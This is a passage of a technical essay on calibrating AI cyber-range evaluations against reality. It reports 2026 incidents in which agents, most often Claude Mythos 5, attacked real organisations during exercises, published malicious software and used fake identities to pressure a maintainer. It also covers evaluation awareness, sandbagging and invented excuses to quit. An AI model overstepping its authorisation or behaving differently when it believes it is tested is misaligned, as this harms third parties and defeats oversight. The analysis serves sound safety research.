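Owners have to consent to authorised tests. The university already had a policy that protects people who report security flaws, scanned its machines every month, and had staff willing to supervise. Organisations like that may be harder to break into than average, but a university network is also unusually large and open, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious even for this one case. Owners also choose what to publish. Those who find nothing have little to write about, and those who find flaws they can't fix have good reason to stay silent.

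The NCSC says the new frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but it learns mainly about criminal attacks that somebody detected. If half of all AI-assisted break-ins are noisy and half are quiet, and defenders notice 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, then 89% of the break-ins they know about will be noisy. AISI's basic alerting system missed its agent completely, which suggests that this bias could be large. To count an attack as AI-assisted, investigators must also recognise that AI was involved, which is easier when the attacker uses a well-known framework.

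Staging copies have no ordinary users, which protects real people but also removes the everyday activity in which an intruder could hide. Among other things, AISI's advanced monitoring flagged unexpected traffic from the staging environment. The same traffic might have looked normal on a busy live platform, in which case the exercise makes detection look easier than it is.

Lin and colleagues plan to build runnable copies of real environments so that other researchers can repeat their tests. Running the same agents against a copy of the university network would produce the first paired trials for this kind of work. Even a dozen such pairs, from network owners who agreed before they knew the results, would provide more information about a range's discrepancy than another hundred runs of Zero Energy.

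## Models that react to signs of being tested

The calibration literature can assume that a wiffle ball falls the same way whether or not anyone is timing it. But an AI agent can conclude from its surroundings that they are real or that they are a test, and act on that conclusion. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or stated belief, that someone is testing it.

This makes a sandbox result misleading only if the agent views the sandbox and the real world differently and also acts differently as a result. Let a_s be the share of sandbox runs that the agent treats as tests, and a_r the share of real-world runs that it treats as tests. Let f_test be how often it does whatever the evaluators are counting when it thinks it is in a test, and f_real how often it does so otherwise. If the two settings are identical in every other way, the gap is

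G = (a_s − a_r)(f_test − f_real).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it treats as tests and in 30% of the others. If it treats 99% of sandbox runs and 5% of real runs as tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 10.2% in the sandbox, while the rate in real runs is 29%. If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it treats a run as a test, the gap is zero, however easily it recognises tests.

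### How often GPT-5.2 recognises a test

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether a model recognizes an evaluation. They showed finished conversations to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. A monitor searched the original model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that someone was testing whether it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment). A second monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process itself.

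| Source of the conversations | Detector says "evaluation" | Model states that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public, programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
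| AIME (public, mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private, questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private, programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector recognised private tests about as easily as public ones, so memory of published questions can't explain its success. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The replayed conversations in simulated deployment contain few of these signs. Many of the detector's false alarms in real use involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

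The three measures don't rise and fall together. The scheming tests produced 22 times as many statements about being tested as the cheating tests, but less metagaming. The detector was a separate copy of the model answering a direct question, so its near-perfect score shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it considered while working. For the formula above, the detector's figures are at best an upper limit on a_s.

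None of these tests took place in a cyber range, where hiding the test is probably even harder. In April 2026, AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

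The opposite mistake mattered more in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while working on capture-the-flag challenges. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

| Model | What happened | How the model described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation |
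| An internal research model | It broke into outsiders' accounts, and stopped when it realised they were real | A replica of the internet, until it stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took user data from a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered an outsider's system after trying to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

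Only two of the four models said that their environment was simulated. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, so even a perfect ability to tell real systems from simulated ones wouldn't have stopped it.

In its first account, published in July, Anthropic said that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because of what it had been told. Anthropic later withdrew part of that explanation, saying the account had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

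The clearest sign of bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. This is also a reason for caution about GPT-5.2's scores, since a model can recognise something in isolation and still not act on it 200 steps into a task.

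AISI's case differs because the evaluators deliberately gave the agents internet access, since a human attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluators ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

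Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some prompts were also set up wrongly, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI couldn't determine when, or how firmly, the agent believed that the people it contacted were fictional.

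Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but that is the rate for one difficult and partly faulty challenge. Anthropic's seven runs can't be turned into a rate, because most of the roughly 481 million transcripts the company eventually searched came from models that never had a chance to reach the internet.

### Whether the belief changes the behaviour

To test whether the models' beliefs affected their actions, Anthropic went back to chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence and let the model continue. At one point, Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious software. When Anthropic strengthened the signs that the system was real, the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model carried on in about 45% of cases with or without the stronger signs.

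In this case, f_test and f_real appear nearly equal. But when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated alternative. A two-way split between "test" and "real" is therefore too crude, because the model seems to have ignored evidence that the system was real unless that evidence was conclusive.

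Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. It continued to act against the real company in about 69% of replays, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing the business was years old. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read pages or data. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

An important weakness of these replays is that each begins with a long history of the model already doing something wrong, and that history may itself lead the model to continue. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

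Full simulations avoid the inherited history, but models can again recognize that they are being tested. In Anthropic's recreation of the challenge, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with severe harm, the model had said that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. Some readers may dismiss the results because the model was right.

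Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in AISI's own simulated replications, Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

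This seems right for Mythos 5, because editing the evidence changed its statements far more than its actions, and it had already made the same excuse on the real internet. The case is weaker for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which did severe harm only after saying that the environment was simulated. Anthropic concedes that messages written by a language model may have revealed the simulation.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the newer models' lower rates come from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Awareness can raise or lower the measured rate. A model that thinks nobody in the sandbox is real may do more harm there than it would outside, while one that thinks its conduct is being graded may do less. Evaluators who know only that a model recognised the test therefore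 can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also recognise a capability test and fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose an agent can break into 80% of the target networks but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of sandbox runs as tests. Its success rate in the sandbox is 0.8%, and it has a 91% chance of failing all 12 runs. If it fails them all, the evaluators would report an upper bound of 22% on its success rate. If the agent mistakes only 5% of real networks for tests, it breaks into 76% of them.

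This kind of failure undermines upper bounds on an agent's capabilities but not Barnett and Thiergart's lower bounds, because an agent can't complete an attack beyond its abilities just by recognizing that it is being tested.

None of the 2026 incidents is an example of sandbagging. The agents tried far too hard, and the runs in Anthropic's cases took 10 to 34 hours of active work. The early version of Opus 4.6 did try to give up eight times, but it had accidentally made its target unreachable.

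Anthropic found a milder form of avoidable failure in Mythos 5's training. A classifier flagged about 2% of late training episodes for biased reasoning. In 18.6% of all flagged episodes, the model invented an excuse to give up, such as declaring a task impossible after reconsidering whether it was. If that share also held late in training, fewer than one late episode in 200 included such an excuse, too few to distort most scores. The same habit on a long cyber range would look just like inability, though these excuses aren't evidence of a strategy.

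Detecting strategic sandbagging is a separate research problem. In December 2025, AISI described an auditing game, a staged contest in which it evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Evaluators can also consider whether the model would gain anything by failing. An attacker who controls the prompt can describe a real target as an exercise, or a practice target as real, and will use whichever description works better. Testers who want an upper bound on misuse should try both descriptions.

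### A gap that changes with each release

Different models can react differently to the same sandbox. In Anthropic's recreated challenge, the rate of severe harm was 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5. Extending the trend from the first three models would have given a badly wrong prediction for Opus 5. By contrast, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

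These are all simulated rates, so they don't measure the discrepancy. But the models reacted to different things in the replays, so a single correction for all of them is implausible. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay from the Mythos 5 incident and in almost none from the internal research model's incident, where even Mythos 5 stopped about 38% of the time. Each replay tested only the next step in a history that another model had written, so a full run might go differently. Still, a correction for Opus 5 based on one of these situations would have failed in the other.

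In Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms, evaluators could add the signs of a test to the conditions x. That would help if they could list the signs and if behaviour changed smoothly with them. But adding one line took Mythos 5 from about 45% to zero on its original route, and the next model may react to signs that nobody has thought to record.

### Containment against realism

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the work. Evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test, whereas before they had it by default.

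OpenAI's most advanced models now interact with a stored version of the web during training, Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for both training and evaluation, which the company had its strongest models attack to find weaknesses.

These changes are clearly justified, since a measurement isn't worth an attack on a stranger, but they make scores harder to interpret. Real attackers can download a tool, read about last week's vulnerability or write to an employee. An agent without internet access can do none of these unless evaluators provide a substitute, and without one its score understates what attackers who are online could do. But the agent also can't look up published solutions, which had made some scores too high. Nobody has published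 the net effect, and it probably differs from range to range. Scores from before and after the change come from different sandboxes, so a difference between them doesn't measure the models' progress.

AISI hopes to keep more realism by controlling individual connections instead of blocking everything. An agent could then download approved tools but not contact a stranger. But many real attacks involve deceiving people. Testing this in a contained environment requires either consenting volunteers or simulated people, whom the agent may recognise as simulated.

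Suppose 99 of every 100 networks that a model encounters during training and testing are replicas, and it then finds evidence 20 times as likely on a real network as on a replica. The odds that the network is real are 20 to 99, which is a probability of about 17%. The model would be right to think it was probably in a simulation, but a 17% chance of harming real people is still much too high to justify an attack. Evidence this strong also becomes harder to find as developers make their replicas more convincing. It therefore seems safer to train models to stay within their authorisation wherever they think they are than to rely on them to tell a replica from the real internet.

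### Which statistical methods survive

Even the simple calculation for 12 runs can fail here, because it assumes that the runs are independent. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents discovered and used. In the worst case, one agent finds a way through and the other 11 follow its directions. The 12 successes would then count as only one independent success, and the lower bound on the success rate would fall from 78% to 5%. Isolating the runs from one another fixes this, so stricter containment makes this calculation more reliable.

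The discrepancy function is harder to estimate for models that react to signs of being tested. A Gaussian process estimates it from nearby conditions, but two sandboxes that differ by only one sentence can produce opposite behaviour. Vincent and colleagues' safety margin α is no easier to choose. For a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, α might have to be close to 1, which would make the sandbox result uninformative.

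Methods that correct the sandbox with real outcomes are more reliable. If an agent never misbehaves in the sandbox, every simulated score fᵢ in SureSim is zero, and the estimate reduces to the average of the real trials. The evaluators gain nothing from the simulated runs, but the interval is still valid. Betting certificates are similarly safe because simulated results affect only the stakes.

Both methods assume that the agent behaves in the real trials as it would in deployment. An authorised test on a company's network uses real machines, but the agent may read in its instructions that the owner has agreed and that evaluators are watching. This may not matter much for a claim about misuse, because a criminal can write the same instructions and lie, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what an agent would do without permission. How often Opus 4.7 acted against the real company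 depended mostly on whether it thought it was authorised, so even a thousand authorised trials could give a very precise but wrong estimate of how often it would act without permission.

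## Bounding the gap by expert judgement

When real trials are too few, too dangerous or too unlike deployment, evaluators can't measure the discrepancy. Scientists who simulate oil fields, epidemics and galaxies often face the same shortage of data. They ask experts to estimate the likely size of the discrepancy beforehand, usually as a mean and a standard deviation, and include this estimate in every later calculation.

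Estimating the discrepancy from a handful of observations is a poor alternative to expert judgement. The *Discussion* of informal methods in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a software package that builds emulators, warns that overfitting then dominates, so the estimate mostly reflects chance features of those observations.

### Ruling out simulator settings

Oil engineers use the term history matching for adjusting a reservoir model until it reproduces the recorded production and pressure. In the 1990s Craig, Goldstein and colleagues turned this from a search for one match into a search for every setting that matches acceptably. The method gives each setting θ an implausibility,

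I(θ) = |z − m(θ)| / √(V_em + V_disc + V_obs),

where z is the real observation and m(θ) is the emulator's prediction of the simulator's output. The three variances are the emulator's own uncertainty, the judged discrepancy and the observation error.

Analysts commonly discard a setting when I exceeds 3. This cut-off comes from a theorem by Pukelsheim, which *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* calls powerful and underused. At least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean, even if it is lopsided. The experts therefore don't need to specify the distribution's shape.

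Suppose an agent breaks into 30% of real networks in authorised tests, while an emulator predicts 60% for a cyber range whose simulated defender notices 5% of the attacker's actions. The standard deviations are 0.05 for the emulator, 0.10 for the discrepancy and 0.08 for the observation, which is what about 33 real tests would give. Then

I = 0.30 / √(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.08²) = 0.30 / 0.137 ≈ 2.2,

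and a detection rate of 5% remains possible. Without the discrepancy term, the denominator shrinks to 0.094, I rises to about 3.2, and the evaluators reject the setting. They would then probably choose a higher detection rate to explain a gap that might come from something else the range leaves out. *Constraints on galaxy formation models from the galaxy stellar mass function* (2016) makes the general point that an analysis without discrepancy is meaningful only if the simulator matches reality exactly at some setting.

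The result depends heavily on the judged discrepancy. The setting would be kept at any value above 0.033. At 0.10, no amount of data could reject it, because even a perfect emulator and unlimited real tests would only raise I to 3.

#### Seventeen inputs and one universe

In *Galaxy Formation*, Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014) applied the method to Galform, a simulator of how galaxies form. Galform has 17 uncertain inputs and takes about 20 hours per run. Trying every combination of just two values per input would take 131,072 runs.

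They compared the simulator's output with counts of real galaxies at different brightnesses, in waves. In each wave they ran the simulator, fitted emulators to the results and discarded the implausible settings. The next wave covered only the settings that remained. *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* (2010) explains that one wave isn't enough, since many settings survive at first only because the emulator is still uncertain about them.

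| Wave | Simulator runs | Share of settings remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 1,414 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1,620 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2,011 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.039% |

None of the first 993 runs was an acceptable match. The last 2,000 runs included 306 that passed a stricter cut-off of 2.5, all better than any match the cosmologists had found before. The team stopped refining the emulators once the emulators' variance was smaller than the combined variance of the discrepancy and observation error, because more precision would have ruled out little more.

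The discrepancy had three parts. The first covered nine less important inputs that the team held fixed in the early waves. The second covered the unknown arrangement of dark matter, which they assessed by comparing simulations of 40 different regions. For the third, a cosmologist judged how far the full model would differ from the real universe. He also stated which errors were likely to occur together. For example, a model with too much matter would tend to have too many galaxies at several brightnesses. The team then checked how much their results depended on his figures.

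History matching can also reject every setting. Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, point out that this exposes wrong assumptions, coding errors or badly specified uncertainties, whereas other calibration methods return a posterior distribution however bad the fit. So real data can show that an expert's estimate of the discrepancy is too small. An enormous estimate would never be contradicted this way, but it would also prevent history matching from ruling out any setting.

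### Building up the discrepancy from known defects

Most experts can name things that are wrong with a cyber range, but few can say offhand how far it is from reality. The method on mogp-emulator's page on expert assessment starts from a list of these defects. The expert breaks them into parts that are as independent as possible and judges how much fixing each one would change the output. An expert who doesn't want to commit to a number can give a range. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the discrepancy.

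Experiments can replace some of these judgements. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides discrepancy into an internal part, which researchers can assess by changing the simulator, and an external part, which they can't. For a cyber range, the effects of a bigger token budget or an AI defender are internal, because evaluators can run the range with either one. The difference between an AI defender and a human security team is external until somebody puts human defenders into the range. Anything that evaluators lack the time or money to test also counts as external.

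Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a standard predator-prey model. They began with a cautious discrepancy of 15% of the output, which left 60 of 750 runs as plausible matches. They then reran one of these matches 200 times with slightly different starting populations and with birth, predation and death rates that drifted over time. Even with a further 2% added for all external sources of discrepancy, the total was well below 15%. When they repeated this for the other plausible runs, the discrepancy varied substantially between runs, so an average would have misrepresented it.

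This was an easy test because the "real" data came from a more complex simulation that the team built, and its rates drifted over time much as they did in the reruns, though along a different curve. In a real application, nobody knows which features are missing, and the external 2% would have to cover all of them.

#### An imaginary better simulator

Kennedy and O'Hagan's assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the simulator causes problems when experts consider an improved simulator. Suppose they apply it to both today's cyber range and next year's, which will have a simulated security team. Using the same best setting for both, and treating each discrepancy as independent of its range, commits them to beliefs they may not hold about how the two ranges are related.

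Goldstein and Rougier, in *Reified Bayesian Modelling and Inference for Physical Systems* (2009), avoid this by imagining a reified model f\*, a simulator so good that the experts can think of no way to improve it. They make the independence assumption only there:

y = f\*(θ\*, w\*) + ε\*.

Here y is reality, θ\* is the best setting, w\* is any settings the improvements add, and ε\* is the remaining error. The existing simulator gives information about reality only because it gives information about f\*.

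Nobody can run f\*, but statisticians can build an emulator for it by taking the existing simulator's emulator and widening its uncertainties. Suppose an agent's success rate in a cyber range falls by 0.3 percentage points with each extra machine. An ordinary discrepancy with a standard deviation of 10 points moves the whole line up or down. In the reified version the slope is uncertain too, say by 0.1 points per machine, so the interval widens with distance from the evidence, as it should in extrapolation. If the uncertainty is 10 points for networks of 40 machines, it grows to √(10² + 16²) ≈ 19 points for networks of 200.

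Experts with a specific improvement in mind can add it explicitly. They might imagine a human analyst who responds v minutes after an alarm, so that an infinite v reproduces the existing range. Goldstein and Rougier similarly added a notional compartment to a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation. According to mogp-emulator's page on the theory, the remaining error is often far easier to judge, because the experts have already accounted for the defects they know about. It may still be large, and for a cyber range it would include every defence that none of the experts had thought of.

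### How well experts judge

Ranges that people are 90% sure of tend to miss the truth much more than 10% of the time. *Cooke's Classical Model* (De Nooy, 2025) examines a method for combining expert judgements when no historical data are available. The organisers ask the experts the questions they care about along with others whose answers they already know or will soon learn. They score each expert on how often the true answers fall inside the stated ranges and on how narrow those ranges are, and give more weight to those who score well.

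If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten test questions and only five contain the true answer, the organisers have good reason to doubt the rest of that expert's ranges. Someone whose ranges were as reliable as stated would do that badly about once in 600 attempts.

The limited evidence from cyber evaluation isn't encouraging. GPT-6 Astra did better on challenges Irregular had labelled "Hard" than on those labelled "Medium", and the specialists behind Zero Energy missed a misconfigured router. Neither case tested an expert's stated range for the discrepancy, but both concern the kind of knowledge experts need to judge it.

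Evaluators could easily collect better evidence. Before they switch on a defender or raise a token budget, they could ask several experts to predict the new success rate, then score the predictions a day later. This would identify people who understand cyber ranges, but evaluators would need at least a few authorised tests to find out whether the same people can predict the difference between a range and a real company.

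### How large a gap would overturn the claim

Evaluators can also work backwards by calculating how large the discrepancy would have to be to make a claim false, then asking whether anyone finds a discrepancy that large believable. The following calculation illustrates this with effects borrowed from experiments that measured different things.

#### A claim that an agent can do something

An agent that succeeds in 12 of 12 sandbox runs has a lower bound of 0.78 on its success rate there, which corresponds to odds of 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5. Suppose the claim is that the agent would succeed against at least 10% of real networks, which corresponds to odds of at least 0.11. The claim is then false only if moving to real networks cuts the odds by a factor of about 32 or more.

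The table compares that figure with effects from the experiments on defenders and security controls.

| Change to the test | Cut in the odds | 0.78 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One machine in 30 defended by an AI agent | 1.3-fold at most | 0.73 |
| Built-in security controls switched on | about 5-fold | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 defends a 13-machine enterprise network | 6.4-fold | 0.35 |
| Every machine defended by AI agents | no upper limit | as low as 0 |
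| *Cut needed to overturn the claim* | *32-fold* | *0.10* |

The third row compares 6 captured machines with 11 in an undefended session, but the team's other undefended session also ended with 6, which would mean no cut. In the fourth row, the attacker captured nothing in any of eight set-ups. If these count as independent trials, the results are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0 to 31%, so the cut from 0.78 could be 8-fold or unlimited.

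The claim therefore holds against either the security controls or the enterprise defender alone, but not against a defence as thorough as the one in the fourth row. If the effects of the controls and the defender multiply, together they cut the odds by a factor of 5 × 6.4 = 32, which uses up the whole margin. An evaluator could reasonably make the claim for companies with ordinary controls and nobody watching the network, but would need other evidence for companies with an active security team.

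#### A claim that an agent can't

With 0 successes in 12 sandbox runs, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.22, so the odds of success are at most 0.28. The real success rate could exceed 90% only if the odds were at least 32 times higher outside the sandbox, but it isn't reassuring to know that an agent succeeds less than 90% of the time. The claim that it succeeds less than half the time could fail if the odds were only 3.5 times higher. Twelve failures can't support the claim that it succeeds less than 10% of the time, because the upper bound is already above 10%.

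The absence of defenders now supports the claim, and the danger is that attackers will get more out of the model than the evaluators did. In AISI's example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about an 8-fold increase in the odds of success. The new scaffold took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71%, an increase of about 47-fold.

| Sandbox result | Upper bound | After an 8-fold rise | After a 47-fold rise |
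|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 22% | 70% | 93% |
| 0 of 299 | 1% | 8% | 32% |

Even after 299 failures in a row, a scaffold improvement of that size could make a claim of "less than 10%" false. Evaluators who have already used a large budget and a good scaffold can argue that the remaining improvement is smaller, but they have to justify this separately because it doesn't follow from the failed runs.

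### Capping a claim at its weakest evidence

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule that needs no numbers. They list 15 dimensions on which a sandbox can provide evidence, including the realism of its network, the completeness of its logs and how well earlier results carried over to reality. Reviewers grade each dimension as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent for the claim in question, and treat anything unclear as Absent. The support for a deployment claim D is then at most

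L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D),

where e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and Rel(D) contains the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for D.

In one example, an agent does well on simulated websites and tools, and somebody concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The logs and the reproducibility of the tests may both be graded Strong. But no evidence shows that the permission controls would contain the agent in a real account, so containment is graded Absent, and therefore the claim is too. More test runs wouldn't change that. The narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the sandboxed tools can still have strong support.

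When an evaluation uses an undefended cyber range, the rule gives a grade of Absent to the claim that an agent can take over networks with active defenders. The missing defenders don't weaken the opposite claim, that an agent can't take over such networks, and the weakest evidence for that claim is likely to concern elicitation. None of the 15 dimensions covers elicitation directly. The nearest is attack injection, for which Singh and colleagues list a weak attacker model as the typical failure. Evaluators who use the rule for dangerous capabilities should add elicitation as a separate dimension.

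#### Grades against probabilities

An alternative is to put a probability on each assumption and combine them. If an argument needs five assumptions and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 59% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if no two ever fail together. It reaches 90%, the figure for the weakest assumption, only if all five hold or fail together. Singh and colleagues are clear that their rule sets a cap and doesn't give a probability of safety or prove that several Strong grades are jointly enough, but a reader who sees "Strong" may forget this.

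The rule can also be too severe. The claim that an agent succeeds against at least 1% of real networks is false only if the odds of success are about 350 times lower than the lower bound of 0.78 implies. Evidence about timeouts on real servers may be Absent, but it is hard to imagine timeouts having an effect that large. A reviewer can therefore leave timeouts out of Rel(D), but only after judging how large their effect might be, so choosing the dimensions requires the numerical estimates that the grades were meant to avoid.

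For comparison, suppose experts have judged three defects of an undefended range on the log-odds scale, where effects add. These figures are invented.

| Defect | Expected effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No human defenders | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Planted flaws | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Weak elicitation | +0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total, if independent | −2.2 | 1.4 |

A 32-fold cut is −3.46 on this scale. If the total effect follows a normal distribution, a cut at least that large has a 19% chance, so the agent is about 81% likely to succeed against at least 10% of real networks, even if its sandbox success rate is only 0.78. Under the weakest-evidence rule, the same claim would be unsupported if the real networks have defenders. The probabilistic answer is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, because it uses the size of the margin. But it depends entirely on three judgements, and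 the rule identifies the one that has no evidence. It makes sense to apply the rule first and then devote most of the elicitation effort, or the next experiment, to the dimension with the lowest grade.

### The objection of false precision

A critic can fairly call the 19% a guess put through a formula. Singh and colleagues use grades partly because they think a numerical score would imply precision that the evidence rarely supports.

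The 19% figure depends heavily on the experts' judgements. If the experts were overconfident and the total standard deviation should be twice as large, the figure rises to 33%. If instead human defenders have an expected effect of −3 rather than −2, it rises to 43%. An evaluator who reports only "19%" is misleading people, and the critic is right about that practice.

Leaving out the judged discrepancy amounts to guessing that it is zero, which hardly anyone who builds cyber ranges would defend. Goldstein and colleagues consider even a crude allowance of 10% far better than none. Verbal grades are also guesses, but less precise ones. Two reviewers can both write "Moderate" while one expects a 2-fold cut in the odds and the other a 20-fold cut, and no later result could show which was wrong.

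Carrying a judgement through a calculation also doesn't have to make the answer look precise. With the figures in the table, a sandbox success rate of 78% gives a 95% interval of 2% to 86% for the real success rate, which is wide enough to show readers how uncertain the experts are.

The 32-fold margin is less exposed to the objection because it requires no estimate of the discrepancy, but it does depend on the odds scale. With 120 successes in 120 runs, the lower bound rises to 0.975 and the margin to about 356-fold, even though the extra runs used the same undefended range and provide no evidence about defenders. If a security team shut the agent out completely, the discrepancy would exceed either margin. Evaluators should therefore report the margin together with the specific defences they think could exceed it.

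Evaluators should record the experts' estimates before any real tests take place. If the experts predict a success rate between 2% and 86%, even a dozen authorised tests are unlikely to contradict them. If they predict between 20% and 35% and the agent then succeeds in 10 of 12 tests, it will be clear that their judgement was poor, and the next group of experts can start with a wider range.
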